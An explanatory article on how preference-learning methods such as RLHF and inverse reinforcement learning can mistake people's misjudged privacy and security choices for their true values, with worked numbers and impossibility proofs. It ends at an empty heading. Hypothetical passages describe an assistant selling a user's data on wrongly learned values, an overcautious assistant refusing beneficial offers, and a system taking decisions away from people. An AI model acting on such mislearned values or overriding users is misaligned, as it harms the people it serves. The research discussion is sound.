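# Learning human values from choices that people misjudge, such as privacy and security tradeoffs

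## Choices, preferences and how machines learn from them

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for working out what people want, mostly from what they choose. Recommender systems, chat assistants and software agents all use it because no programmer can write down in advance everything a user values. The methods work well when people choose what is good for them by their own standards, but badly when people misjudge what they are choosing. Decisions about personal data and computer security are easy to misjudge because the benefit appears on the screen immediately, while any harm comes later and from somewhere else.

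Suppose a shopping app offers a customer two dollars off her order if she agrees to new data terms, which let the company sell her location history. She taps "accept" without opening them. An AI assistant that manages her phone logs the tap, infers that she cares little about privacy, and from then on approves similar requests for her. The inference might be right, but the assistant can't tell from the tap alone whether she knew what such terms usually contain and thought two dollars a fair price for a dull record of trips to work, or had no idea that they covered her location and would have refused if she had known. In the second case, the assistant has learned a value she does not hold.

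### Revealed and stated preference

Economists would say that the assistant inferred a revealed preference, which is what a person is taken to want based on what they choose. The idea goes back to 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson published "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" in *Economica*. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, which originally meant an amount of felt satisfaction. They had spent decades narrowing the concept because nobody could observe it. Samuelson complained that even the newest theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

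His alternative began with choices. In *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory, Hands describes its core as a requirement of consistency. If a person chooses A when B is available, they will choose B only when A is not. Someone who buys tea on Monday when she could have had coffee, and coffee on Tuesday when she could have had tea, breaks this rule. The rule was attractive because it doesn't refer to what goes on in her head. A standard graduate textbook that Hands quotes recommends the approach because its assumptions concern choices, which an economist can observe, unlike preferences.

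A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an interview or an instruction to an AI system. Economists long distrusted stated preferences. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, recalls that students used to learn that "a good economist believes what people do, not what they say". A survey answer has no consequences for the respondent and is usually about a hypothetical situation. An academic review for the water regulator of England and Wales, Ofwat (2023), treats this as a strength as well as a weakness, because hypothetical questions can be used to value changes that nobody has made yet.

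Official practice still ranks choices above survey answers. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, suggests valuing a free park by the time and money that visitors spend getting there. Officials should ask people what they would pay only where robust data on behaviour is missing, since survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Yet the manual also warns that market prices mislead when a product is worse for consumers than they realise. This is a problem for anyone who trusts choices over words, because the purchases already reflect the buyers' mistake. But words do not always convey preferences more accurately. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment with AI agents, found that people on average conveyed their preferences better through past choices than through a written prompt, largely because they struggled to put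 those preferences into words.

Manski's own objection to relying on choices alone is more basic. Samuelson worked with choices whose results the buyer knows. When the results are uncertain, a choice depends on how much the person values each outcome and how likely they think it is, so many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same choice. Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, given what they know. Manski uses a model of schooling to show how that assumption can go wrong. Suppose young people have no private knowledge of their own ability, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account when they forecast what a degree would earn them. Having assumed the wrong beliefs, the researcher may conclude from their decisions that they do not care about the returns to schooling, even if they care a good deal.

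The classic defence of assuming that people have correct beliefs compares them to an expert pool player, who predicts where a ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski replies that the pool player has a stable table and plenty of practice, and that most economic decisions lack both. People who accept terms on how their data is used have even less chance to learn from experience. If a fraudster calls a customer two years after she accepted such terms, she usually can't tell whether the two are related.

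### Demonstrations, comparisons and clicks

Machine learning adopted from economics the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose, and applies it to several kinds of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it, and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. If a driver slows well before every crossing, for example, the program might infer a large penalty for passing close to pedestrians.

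Developers tune chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly under the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in preparing a model for use. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on the result of the check. They still rely on human preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to measure, where they have no answer key for correcting raters' mistakes.

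Clicks are the easiest evidence to collect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that many papers on recommender systems treat the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and presume that people find these items most rewarding. They trace this approach, along with IRL and RLHF, to the same tradition in economics. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise identifies revealed preference theory as the basis of RLHF and of direct preference optimization, a related method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

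Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme covers nearly all such evidence. The scheme needs a set of options the person chose from and a mapping from each option to its consequences. When someone switches a robot off, for instance, the options are "off" and "do nothing". "Off" maps to the robot stopping where it is, and "do nothing" maps to whatever the robot was about to do, so the robot can infer that its plan was worse than standing still.

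The scheme shows where the shopping case can go wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get the set of options wrong when nobody has spelled it out, and the customer may not have noticed that she could decline and still place her order. The mapping from options to outcomes is even less reliable, because the assistant maps "accept" to the sale of her location history, while she thought of it as a way to get two dollars off.

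### The noisily rational model

People are not perfectly consistent, so a learner needs some allowance for error. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics:

P(choose a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The probability that a person picks option a grows exponentially with its value to them. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; to get an actual probability, one divides by the sum of the same expression over all the options. With only two options, a and b, this works out as

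P(choose a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (value of a − value of b)))

so only the difference in value matters. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, identifies the comparison model in RLHF as the binary logit, which economists have long fitted to human choices.

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises their chance of picking the better option approaches 100%. If a is worth one unit more than b, a person with β = 1 picks a about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95% of the time. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, among all patterns of choice whose average reward is within a given margin of the best, it requires the fewest other assumptions about the person. A wider margin means a lower β.

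Given the formula, a program can learn a person's reward function by Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function. When the person makes a choice, the program calculates how likely that choice would have been under each candidate, and shifts probability towards the candidates that made it likely. Someone who puts a low value on privacy is more likely to accept a set of data terms than someone who puts a high value on it, so each acceptance lowers the program's estimate of how much the person values privacy.

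These methods allow only for random error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix the rationality parameter β at one value for every rater and every comparison, which treats departures from a person's real preferences as uniform noise. Random noise is fairly harmless, because even if users slip on one choice in ten, enough data will still show which option they prefer. But people also err systematically, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, and more data does not correct errors that always go in the same direction.

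One way to loosen the assumption is to replace an option's real value in the formula with the person's current estimate of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does this and assumes that the estimate approaches the truth as the person gains experience. That seems reasonable for someone learning to cook, but much less so for someone agreeing to data terms, for the reason Manski gave about the pool player.

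Rawat's account of the two fields suggests why machine learning adopted the formula more readily than the doubts about it. Economists who fit choice models worry first about whether a quantity is identifiable, meaning that it could in principle be recovered from the kind of data they have, given enough of it. Engineers in reinforcement learning have usually taken the objective as given and worried about how to reach it. When they learn values from people, they have to infer the objective from data, so they face the economists' problem of identifiability too.

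### How a choice can misstate its costs

A misjudged choice is one that a person makes on a mistaken view of its costs, benefits or consequences. For privacy and security the mistake usually concerns cost, so it helps to keep apart the perceived cost, the expected harm as the chooser sees it, and the true cost, the expected harm as it is. The two can differ for several reasons:

- False belief: a user shares "anonymous" location data, unaware that her home address is easy to read off it.
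- Inattention: a user accepts terms without opening them, so the clause on resale never enters the decision.
- Present bias, which is extra weight on whatever happens now, so that people later reverse their plans: a user means to turn on two-step login this weekend, and means it again the next.
- Framing and defaults: a user leaves a ticked consent box ticked, and would have left an empty one empty.
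- Fatigue: an office worker reads the first permission request of the day and approves the fortieth unread.

Framing and defaults are part of what behavioural economists call choice architecture, the way a designer presents options, including their order and any extra steps. They make it harder for a program to learn preferences from choices because someone other than the chooser controls them. If a company moves the "decline" button to a second screen, more users will accept, and a program that ignores the layout will wrongly infer that their preferences have changed.

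People who rate answers for RLHF can make the same errors of judgment. Horter and colleagues list framing, anchoring on a first impression, and a preference for immediate rewards among the biases that can affect ratings. They add that raters may lack time, attention or care. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that raw preferences often reproduce the failures people say they want to escape.

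Not every regretted or inconsistent choice is a mistake, though. Interviewed by Davey (2018) in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, the AI researcher Owain Evans imagined someone who has promised to clean the house and then cannot resist a last-minute party. This may be a bias, or the person may value living for the moment. We cannot tell which from behaviour alone, and economists disagree about what else should decide it.

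### Two kinds of tradeoff, and the privacy paradox

The phrase "privacy and security tradeoff" has two meanings. Often it means that a person gives up some privacy or safety for convenience or a small reward, as when a customer accepts tracking in exchange for a discount or an employee clicks past a browser warning to reach a page. The person choosing gets the benefit and bears much of the harm, and the evidence is a record of taps and clicks. In politics, the phrase usually means giving up privacy for public security, as when a government collects phone records to find terrorists. The benefits and harms then fall on different people, and the evidence comes mainly from votes and opinion surveys. Neither kind of choice is a good guide to the other. For example, a customer's decision to let a shop track her for two dollars is very weak evidence of whether she thinks the police should read her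 messages.

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to give up data in exchange for convenience. Their stated and revealed preferences differ, but calling this a paradox does not establish which, if either, is the better guide to what people value.

Acquisti (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, describes how scholars disagree about what people's privacy choices show. An economist who trusts revealed preference can take how much people disclose online, and experiments in which they gave up data for tiny rewards, as proof that people do not care much about privacy and need little regulation to protect it. Behavioural researchers answer that people lack information about what happens to their data, and that biases impair their decisions.

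They also dispute that people do so little to protect their privacy. People lower their voices when a stranger walks up, and keep separate email accounts for work and home. On this view, privacy means control over who learns what, so someone who tells a friend a secret is still exercising privacy. The shopping customer's tap would then apply to one shop and one purpose, and would be weak evidence of what the customer would want to share with another app. Acquisti also cites a study of a "reverse" privacy paradox among 255 people in the United States. Most of those who said that privacy was not particularly important to them had still taken steps to protect it.

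## How a misjudged cost becomes a wrong learned value

Suppose the shopping customer gets many offers for her location history, at different prices. Each offer pays her b dollars, and in exchange she runs some risk that a fraudster will use the data to take $200 from her. Under the noisily rational model, her chance of accepting is

P(accept) = σ(β · (b − w·ĥ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same function as in the two-option formula. The symbol ĥ stands for her perceived cost. The weight w is the number of dollars that make up, in her eyes, for one dollar of expected harm. The true cost, h, appears nowhere in the formula, because she can only act on her own estimate.

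The learner does not know her estimate. If it has good data on fraud, the obvious move is to put h in place of ĥ, which amounts to assuming that she knows the odds too. It then fits

P(accept) = σ(β · (b − ŵ·h))

and searches for the weight ŵ that best matches her choices. The two formulas agree on every offer when ŵ·h = w·ĥ, so with enough data the learner settles on

ŵ = w · ĥ/h

Her mistake about the odds has become an error in the estimate of her values, because the noisily rational model has no other way to account for it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a person would have to estimate the value of each action perfectly to fit that model perfectly.

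### The example in numbers

Say the true chance of fraud is 5%, so h is 5% of $200, or $10. The customer thinks the chance is 1%, so ĥ is $2. She minds losing a dollar exactly as much as she likes gaining one, so w = 1. At an offer of $2 she is indifferent and accepts half the time. The learner sees this, divides $2 by $10, and concludes that w = 0.2. With β = 1, her choices and the learner's valuations look like this:

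| Offer | Her chance of accepting | Value to her, as the learner estimates it | Actual expected value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 27% | −$1 | −$9 |
| $3 | 73% | +$1 | −$7 |
| $5 | 95% | +$3 | −$5 |
| $12 | over 99% | +$10 | +$2 |

When the assistant starts answering for her, it takes the $3 offer, which costs her $10 in expected harm. Had she known the true odds, she would have taken that offer less than one time in a thousand. The assistant also does somewhat worse than she would have alone. Out of a hundred $3 offers, she would have accepted about 73 and lost about $510 net, while the assistant accepts all hundred and loses her $700.

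The assistant can then apply the wrong value to other decisions. Suppose it also handles her medical records, where the expected harm from a sale is $20. It will sell them for anything above 0.2 × $20 = $4, when she should hold out for $20, so accepting a $5 offer leaves her $15 worse off. She may understand this risk well, perhaps because a hospital breach was in the news, and would have refused the offer herself. Her misjudgment was only about location data, but the assistant has learned it as a value, and a learner has good reason to apply a person's values to both kinds of data.

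A ratio as low as 0.2 is plausible. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2019) studied a restatement of fuel-economy ratings that affected 1.6 million vehicles, and found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 15 to 38 cents on the purchase price. But *Are Consumers Myopic?* (Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer) compared car prices with gasoline prices and found little sign of such neglect, since buyers seemed to discount future fuel costs at about the interest rates they pay on car loans. So economists disagree about the ratio even for a cost that drivers pay at every fill-up. They at least have a benchmark, since a dollar of fuel should presumably count for a dollar. Nobody has a benchmark for how much a person should mind a stranger knowing where she sleeps, so a learner that arrives at 0.2 has nothing to check it against.

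A person may object to disclosure partly because she values privacy for its own sake and partly because she expects an economic loss. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) separates these two motives. A formula with a single term for harm combines them, although only the expected loss should change when she learns the true odds.

### Caring little and knowing little

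The customer's choices depend only on the product of w and ĥ. A person who gives harm its full weight but expects $2 of it will accept the same offers as one who expects the full $10 but gives it a fifth of the weight. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows the same problem in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (one purely selfish, one that weighs both players' payoffs equally) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish proposers who do so because they expect a lower offer to be too risky.

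Manski proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. If the customer says the chance of fraud is 1%, the learner can calculate that ĥ = $2 and recover w = 1 from the same choices that produced the wrong estimate.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to separate goals from beliefs using choices alone. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares short clips of it moving on a grid. She wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, next to the treasure, and so she prefers the clip in which it heads left. A learner that interprets her choice as if she knew the grid doesn't wrap around will infer a large reward on the left.

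Their alternative scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits both parts, so the false belief ends up in the estimate instead of the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's goals if her preferences between clips match her preferences between the futures she imagines following them. To learn how much the customer minds fraud, though, the method would need comparisons that include clips in which the fraud happens, and a log of accepted offers contains no such clips.

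### When people overestimate a risk

If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the true chance of fraud is 1% and the customer thinks it is 5%, she wants $10 to accept a risk with an expected loss of $2. The learner infers w = 5. Her assistant will then turn down an $8 offer that would have left her $6 better off, and in the medical setting it will demand $100 where $20 would be enough. The assistant is overcautious, and its error may be harder to notice because a refused offer causes no visible damage.

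Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study this direction of error for robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. They use prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk in which people overweight rare events and feel losses more than gains. In their version, a probability p gets the weight exp(−(−ln p)^γ). With γ = 0.61, one of the values they use, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 8%. A learner that assumes people take probabilities at face value can explain the resulting caution only by distorting the reward. In their simulations, such a learner kept making worse decisions than one with the right model, even as it received more comparisons.

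Whether people underestimate or overestimate a privacy risk probably depends on whether they think of the harm. Someone who has never heard of location data being resold gives that risk no weight, while someone whose neighbour lost money to a fraudster may give the risk of fraud too much.

### More data, same answer

A larger record of choices makes the learned weight more precise but leaves it wrong by a factor of five. Suppose that β = 1, that the learner is given this value, and that all the offers are close to $2. After n choices, the standard error on her break-even price is about 2/√n dollars. The 95% confidence interval for the weight is then 0.16 to 0.24 after a hundred choices and 0.196 to 0.204 after ten thousand.

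Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a bound of the same form. One term falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, while another comes from errors in the learner's model of the situation, which further comparisons do not directly reduce. Their setting differs from the customer's because the learner is the one who misreads the situation. Their upper bound also cannot prove that the error must persist, whereas the algebra in the customer's case does.

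In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains why machine learning is prone to this. Standard methods fit a model to predict observed data. A person's values are a latent variable, which the model uses but the data never contain. If some setting of the model's parameters matches reality, fitting the model to predict well will, under technical conditions, find that setting. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the best fit depends on where the data came from. Steinhardt gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve, where data from a different stretch of the curve produce a different line, however many points there are.

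One reader of the post replied that a capable AI would not stay stuck like this, because it would try other kinds of model until one fitted. That would work for the curve but would help less with the customer. The model with w = 0.2 already fits her choices perfectly, so the AI has no reason to look for another.

The damage depends on the size of the mistake. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. If the customer had put the chance of fraud at 4.5% instead of 5%, the learner would have inferred a weight of 0.9, and few of its decisions would have changed. So better models of people are worth having even if they are imperfect.

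### When misjudgments look like noise

People make different mistakes. Suppose half the app's users think the chance of fraud is 1% and half think it is 9%, so that they are right on average, with perceived costs of $2 and $18. Each user has w = 1 and β = 1. At an offer of $5, nearly all of the first half accept and almost nobody else does, so 48% accept overall. At $15, 52% accept. Acceptance barely changes when the offer triples, so a model that pools all users fits best if it treats them as choosing almost at random. Fitted to those two offers, β is about 0.02 instead of 1.

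Economists know a general version of this. According to *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026), leaving out differences between people that are unrelated to the measured variables shrinks a logit model's pooled coefficients toward zero. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) explains that the omitted differences add to the unexplained variation, and because the model fixes the scale of that variation in advance, the coefficients shrink instead. A low β is equivalent to a compressed set of values in this formula. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving β is equivalent to halving every difference in value, so a simulated rater who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time now does so 75% of the time.

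Averaging over the users gave the correct weight here, w = 1, because their mistakes cancelled out. A personal assistant trained on one user at a time would instead learn a weight of 0.2 for some people and 1.8 for others, and would wrongly treat the gap as a difference in values.

Pooling can also mislead a learner when people's mistakes correlate with something the learner observes. Steinhardt imagines a model of drink purchases that lacks weather data, even though people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The model may move the values of hot and cold drinks closer together so that noise can explain the switching, but it may also attribute the change to anything that correlates with temperature. Similarly, if older users hear more about fraud and therefore expect more of it, a learner could conclude that age makes people value privacy.

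### Wrong assumptions about actions, information and plans

A mistaken probability is only one way for a learner to misread a person. In a companion post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can also be wrong about what people can do, what they know and what they are working towards.

If a learner assumes a person could have taken an action that was unavailable to her, it may infer that she strongly prefers to avoid that action. For example, if an app's "decline" button is broken, a learner that assumes the button works could infer that users want to be tracked. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the extreme case, a mistake about the available options can make a learner update toward the opposite of the person's real reward. Deciding what counts as an action also requires a theory of the mind. Steinhardt and Evans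 ask whether a pilot who reflexively hits back when attacked has revealed anything about his values.

Their cases about information are closer to the customer's. Someone walks to a café that has closed, and a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours concludes that she wanted a walk. Someone takes a drug widely known not to work, perhaps because he believes in it, picked up the wrong pill, or wants the side effects. Someone keeps forgetting her passwords, and the learner infers that she intends to keep resetting them.

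Long-term plans can mislead a learner because their payoff comes late. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. The learner allowed for random error but not for procrastination. After six days it was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it on the final day, the learner's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to random error. A second learner, which allowed for present bias, never became confident that she didn't care.

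They also imagine someone who does a boring task, such as studying, for 99 days to reach an important goal, such as passing an exam, on day 100. A program that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that has the right goal but gets a small detail of her plan wrong may well predict less accurately. Logs of online behaviour add to the problem because they record the studying but often miss the exam. Similarly, they miss the harm from a loss of privacy when a fraudster contacts the victim by telephone.

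### Predicting the next choice and serving the person

Whether the customer will accept an offer depends on her perceived cost, so we predict it with b − w·ĥ. Whether she should accept depends on the true cost, so we decide it with b − w·h. The learner's formula, b − ŵ·h, has the same form as b − w·h but always equals b − w·ĥ. It therefore predicts her choices about location data as well as any model could, but it is wrong about whether she should accept any offer between $2 and $10. For offers below $2 or above $10, it gives the right answer despite her mistake.

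Economists use the same distinction when they calculate compensation for consumers. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, separates decision utility, which determines what people buy, from experienced utility, which is what they get out of it, and applies his method to video streaming services that shared customers' information without permission. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, shows how to calculate buyers' losses when a product differs from what they expected, for example to set damages for false advertising. Both calculations require data on what people expected and what happened to them, which purchase records don't contain.

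Steinhardt proposes testing whether a model would still predict well if circumstances changed. In the customer's case, the change would be to tell her that the chance of fraud is 5%. The model was fitted on the assumption that she already knew this, so it still predicts that she will take the $3 offer 73% of the time. If she believes the figure, she will almost never accept the offer, which would show that the model is wrong. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model on situations that nobody has observed, but a company could run this experiment by telling some of its users the chance of fraud.

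Even a model that passed every such test might infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They know enough about addiction to see that it may explain his behaviour, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily write such knowledge down as a formal assumption. Several related impossibility theorems apply to behaviour in general.

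One suggested alternative is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, though it is still hard to turn this into a safe and workable algorithm. For the shopping customer, expert advice looks more useful than a trial period because any harm comes so late.

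## Proofs about separating values from mistakes

The shopping customer's choices could mean either that she cares little about fraud or that she underestimates it. Several proofs show limits on a learner's ability to find the right explanation by itself, even with more data and fewer built-in assumptions. Some of these proofs apply only to a learner that watches and never asks questions or looks up facts.

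### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One is her reward function R, here limited to values between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her beliefs, reasoning and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

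p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's policy π perfectly and only has to work out which planner and which reward function lie behind it. They call a pair compatible if it produces π. In the customer's case, a planner that puts the chance of fraud at 1% and a reward function that gives harm a weight of 1 form one compatible pair. A planner that puts the chance at 5% and a reward function that gives harm a weight of 0.2 form another.

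*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a simpler example. A machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and the switch forces it to act against its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. All three readings fit, even though we know the machine's whole program. The same puzzle arises when someone leaves a consent box as they find it, whether ticked or empty, with the app designer's default acting as the switch.

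### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. They do this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy π. With such a planner, the customer could value anything, because her values would have no effect on what she does.

This is a "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no learning method can succeed without assumptions about the problem. To show how harmful the ignorance can be, Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

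Suppose the assistant must accept or decline a single offer, and each option can be worth anything from −1 to 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, if it picks an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1. By the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret without assumptions about how the customer plans, even if the assistant has watched her all her life.

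Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is alone. Here, "what is" refers to a person's behaviour, and "what ought to be" refers to what an assistant should try to achieve for her.

### Why simplicity does not help

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They then construct three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate, that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

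| Planner | Reward function | What the customer would be like | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces π | Zero for everything | She wants nothing | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does | Copy her, mistakes included |
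| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does | Avoid whatever she would do |

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function generates π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a few more lines, so it is close to the minimum length. The number of extra lines depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. The proof therefore assumes a reasonable language, in which flipping a sign or picking the largest of several numbers takes little code.

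The same trick works on the true pair. We can reverse the sign of everything the customer values and give her a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour is unchanged. Under this new explanation, she wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans as if her wants were reversed. It is only about two minus signs longer than the true explanation, so we can't use simplicity to tell them apart.

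Some of these programs are slow, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting running time as well as length does not rule out the pair with zero rewards. It also does not rule out the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards.

They also claim that the true pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, so a learner guided by simplicity would reject it. They support this claim with arguments but call it a conjecture. A true account of someone's biases would need a great deal of detail. For example, it would have to include how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments of what is irrational also vary with culture, the individual, and even the order of the questions, and nobody has found a simple rule in thousands of years of trying.

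These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might well work through her real beliefs and desires, since these produce it. The true pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but it would only be tied for simplest with several other explanations, including the version with reversed signs.

We also can't use simplicity to decide between the two explanations of the customer's choice, because each needs one unusual number, a weight of 0.2 or a belief of 1%.

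### Normative assumptions

Even so, people constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some premises that they did not get from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner needs some too, and the researchers hope that a small set would be enough for it to infer the rest from data.

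For the customer, one such assumption is that losing a dollar to fraud is at least as bad as losing a dollar any other way. This rules out a weight of 0.2, so she must have underestimated the risk. The assumption is hard to object to, but her record of taps doesn't imply it. Economists have proposed several criteria for deciding when a choice is a mistake, and each relies on an assumption of this kind.

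Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a hand that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call because each is paired with a different belief about who will win.

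They suggest looking at how Alice decides. If she reasons about the cards, she wants the money, and if she reasons about Bob's manner, she wants Bob. This works only if we know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is hard to establish for a computer program and harder for a brain. It would also help to watch her play when she knows Bob's hand. The equivalent for the shopping customer is to tell her the true odds and see what she chooses. They warn, however, that we already use many normative assumptions when we interpret other people.

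Wrong assumptions do more damage when a system can influence the behaviour it learns from. If a company shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, the system may infer that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides a person's values when it leads her to make choices with high regret by her own reward function. This test classifies a consent screen that tricks people into sharing data as manipulative, but applying it requires already knowing their reward function.

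They add that if people pursue their goals imperfectly, a system that knows those goals exactly can score higher by taking decisions away from them. Their mathematics has no term for self-determination, so it includes no penalty for this.

### Unlimited data, and biases people would gladly lose

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion informally. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it is still wide open.

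The customer's table would show that she accepts the $3 offer but refuses it once she learns the true odds. A learner could still infer that the news frightened her into overreacting and that her earlier choice was the considered one, so the table doesn't determine which choice an assistant should respect.

Christiano argues that if we only want a machine to do as well as a person, we can train it to predict her, and more accurate predictions are always better. But a perfectly accurate model would also copy her mistakes. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. Ordinary training can't supply that model, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts of a decision are good. He also doubts that listing all the ways people fall short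 of rationality would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong with two reasons why we call something a bias and not an unusual preference. The first is that people would be happy to lose a bias. Shah said he would accept a well-designed modification that removed his biases. By this criterion, a person's real values are the ones she would still act on after someone explained the consequences. This fits the customer, who would refuse the $3 offer once she understood it. But Shah also doubted his criterion, because when people's words and actions disagree, their actions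 may be the better guide. Someone might say he would gladly lose his taste for late parties and not mean it.

Shah's other reason is that a bias appears in many tasks. A learner could watch a person do several things with different goals, look for one account of her reasoning that applies to all of them, and prefer the account that makes her goals in a new task look simple. He thought this would eliminate every pair on Armstrong's list except the true one and its reverse. The learner could then eliminate the reverse by assuming that people are closer to rational than to perfectly perverse on simple tasks. But he found his proposals unsatisfying for human behaviour as a whole.

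The customer's mistake is harder for this method because it concerns only location data. Her dislike of losing money carries over between tasks, so a learner would do better to look for values that stay the same while beliefs vary. If the insurer states the odds of bank card fraud and she pays full price to insure against it, this suggests that she cares about fraud and has misjudged the location offer.

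### A biased user who looks unbiased

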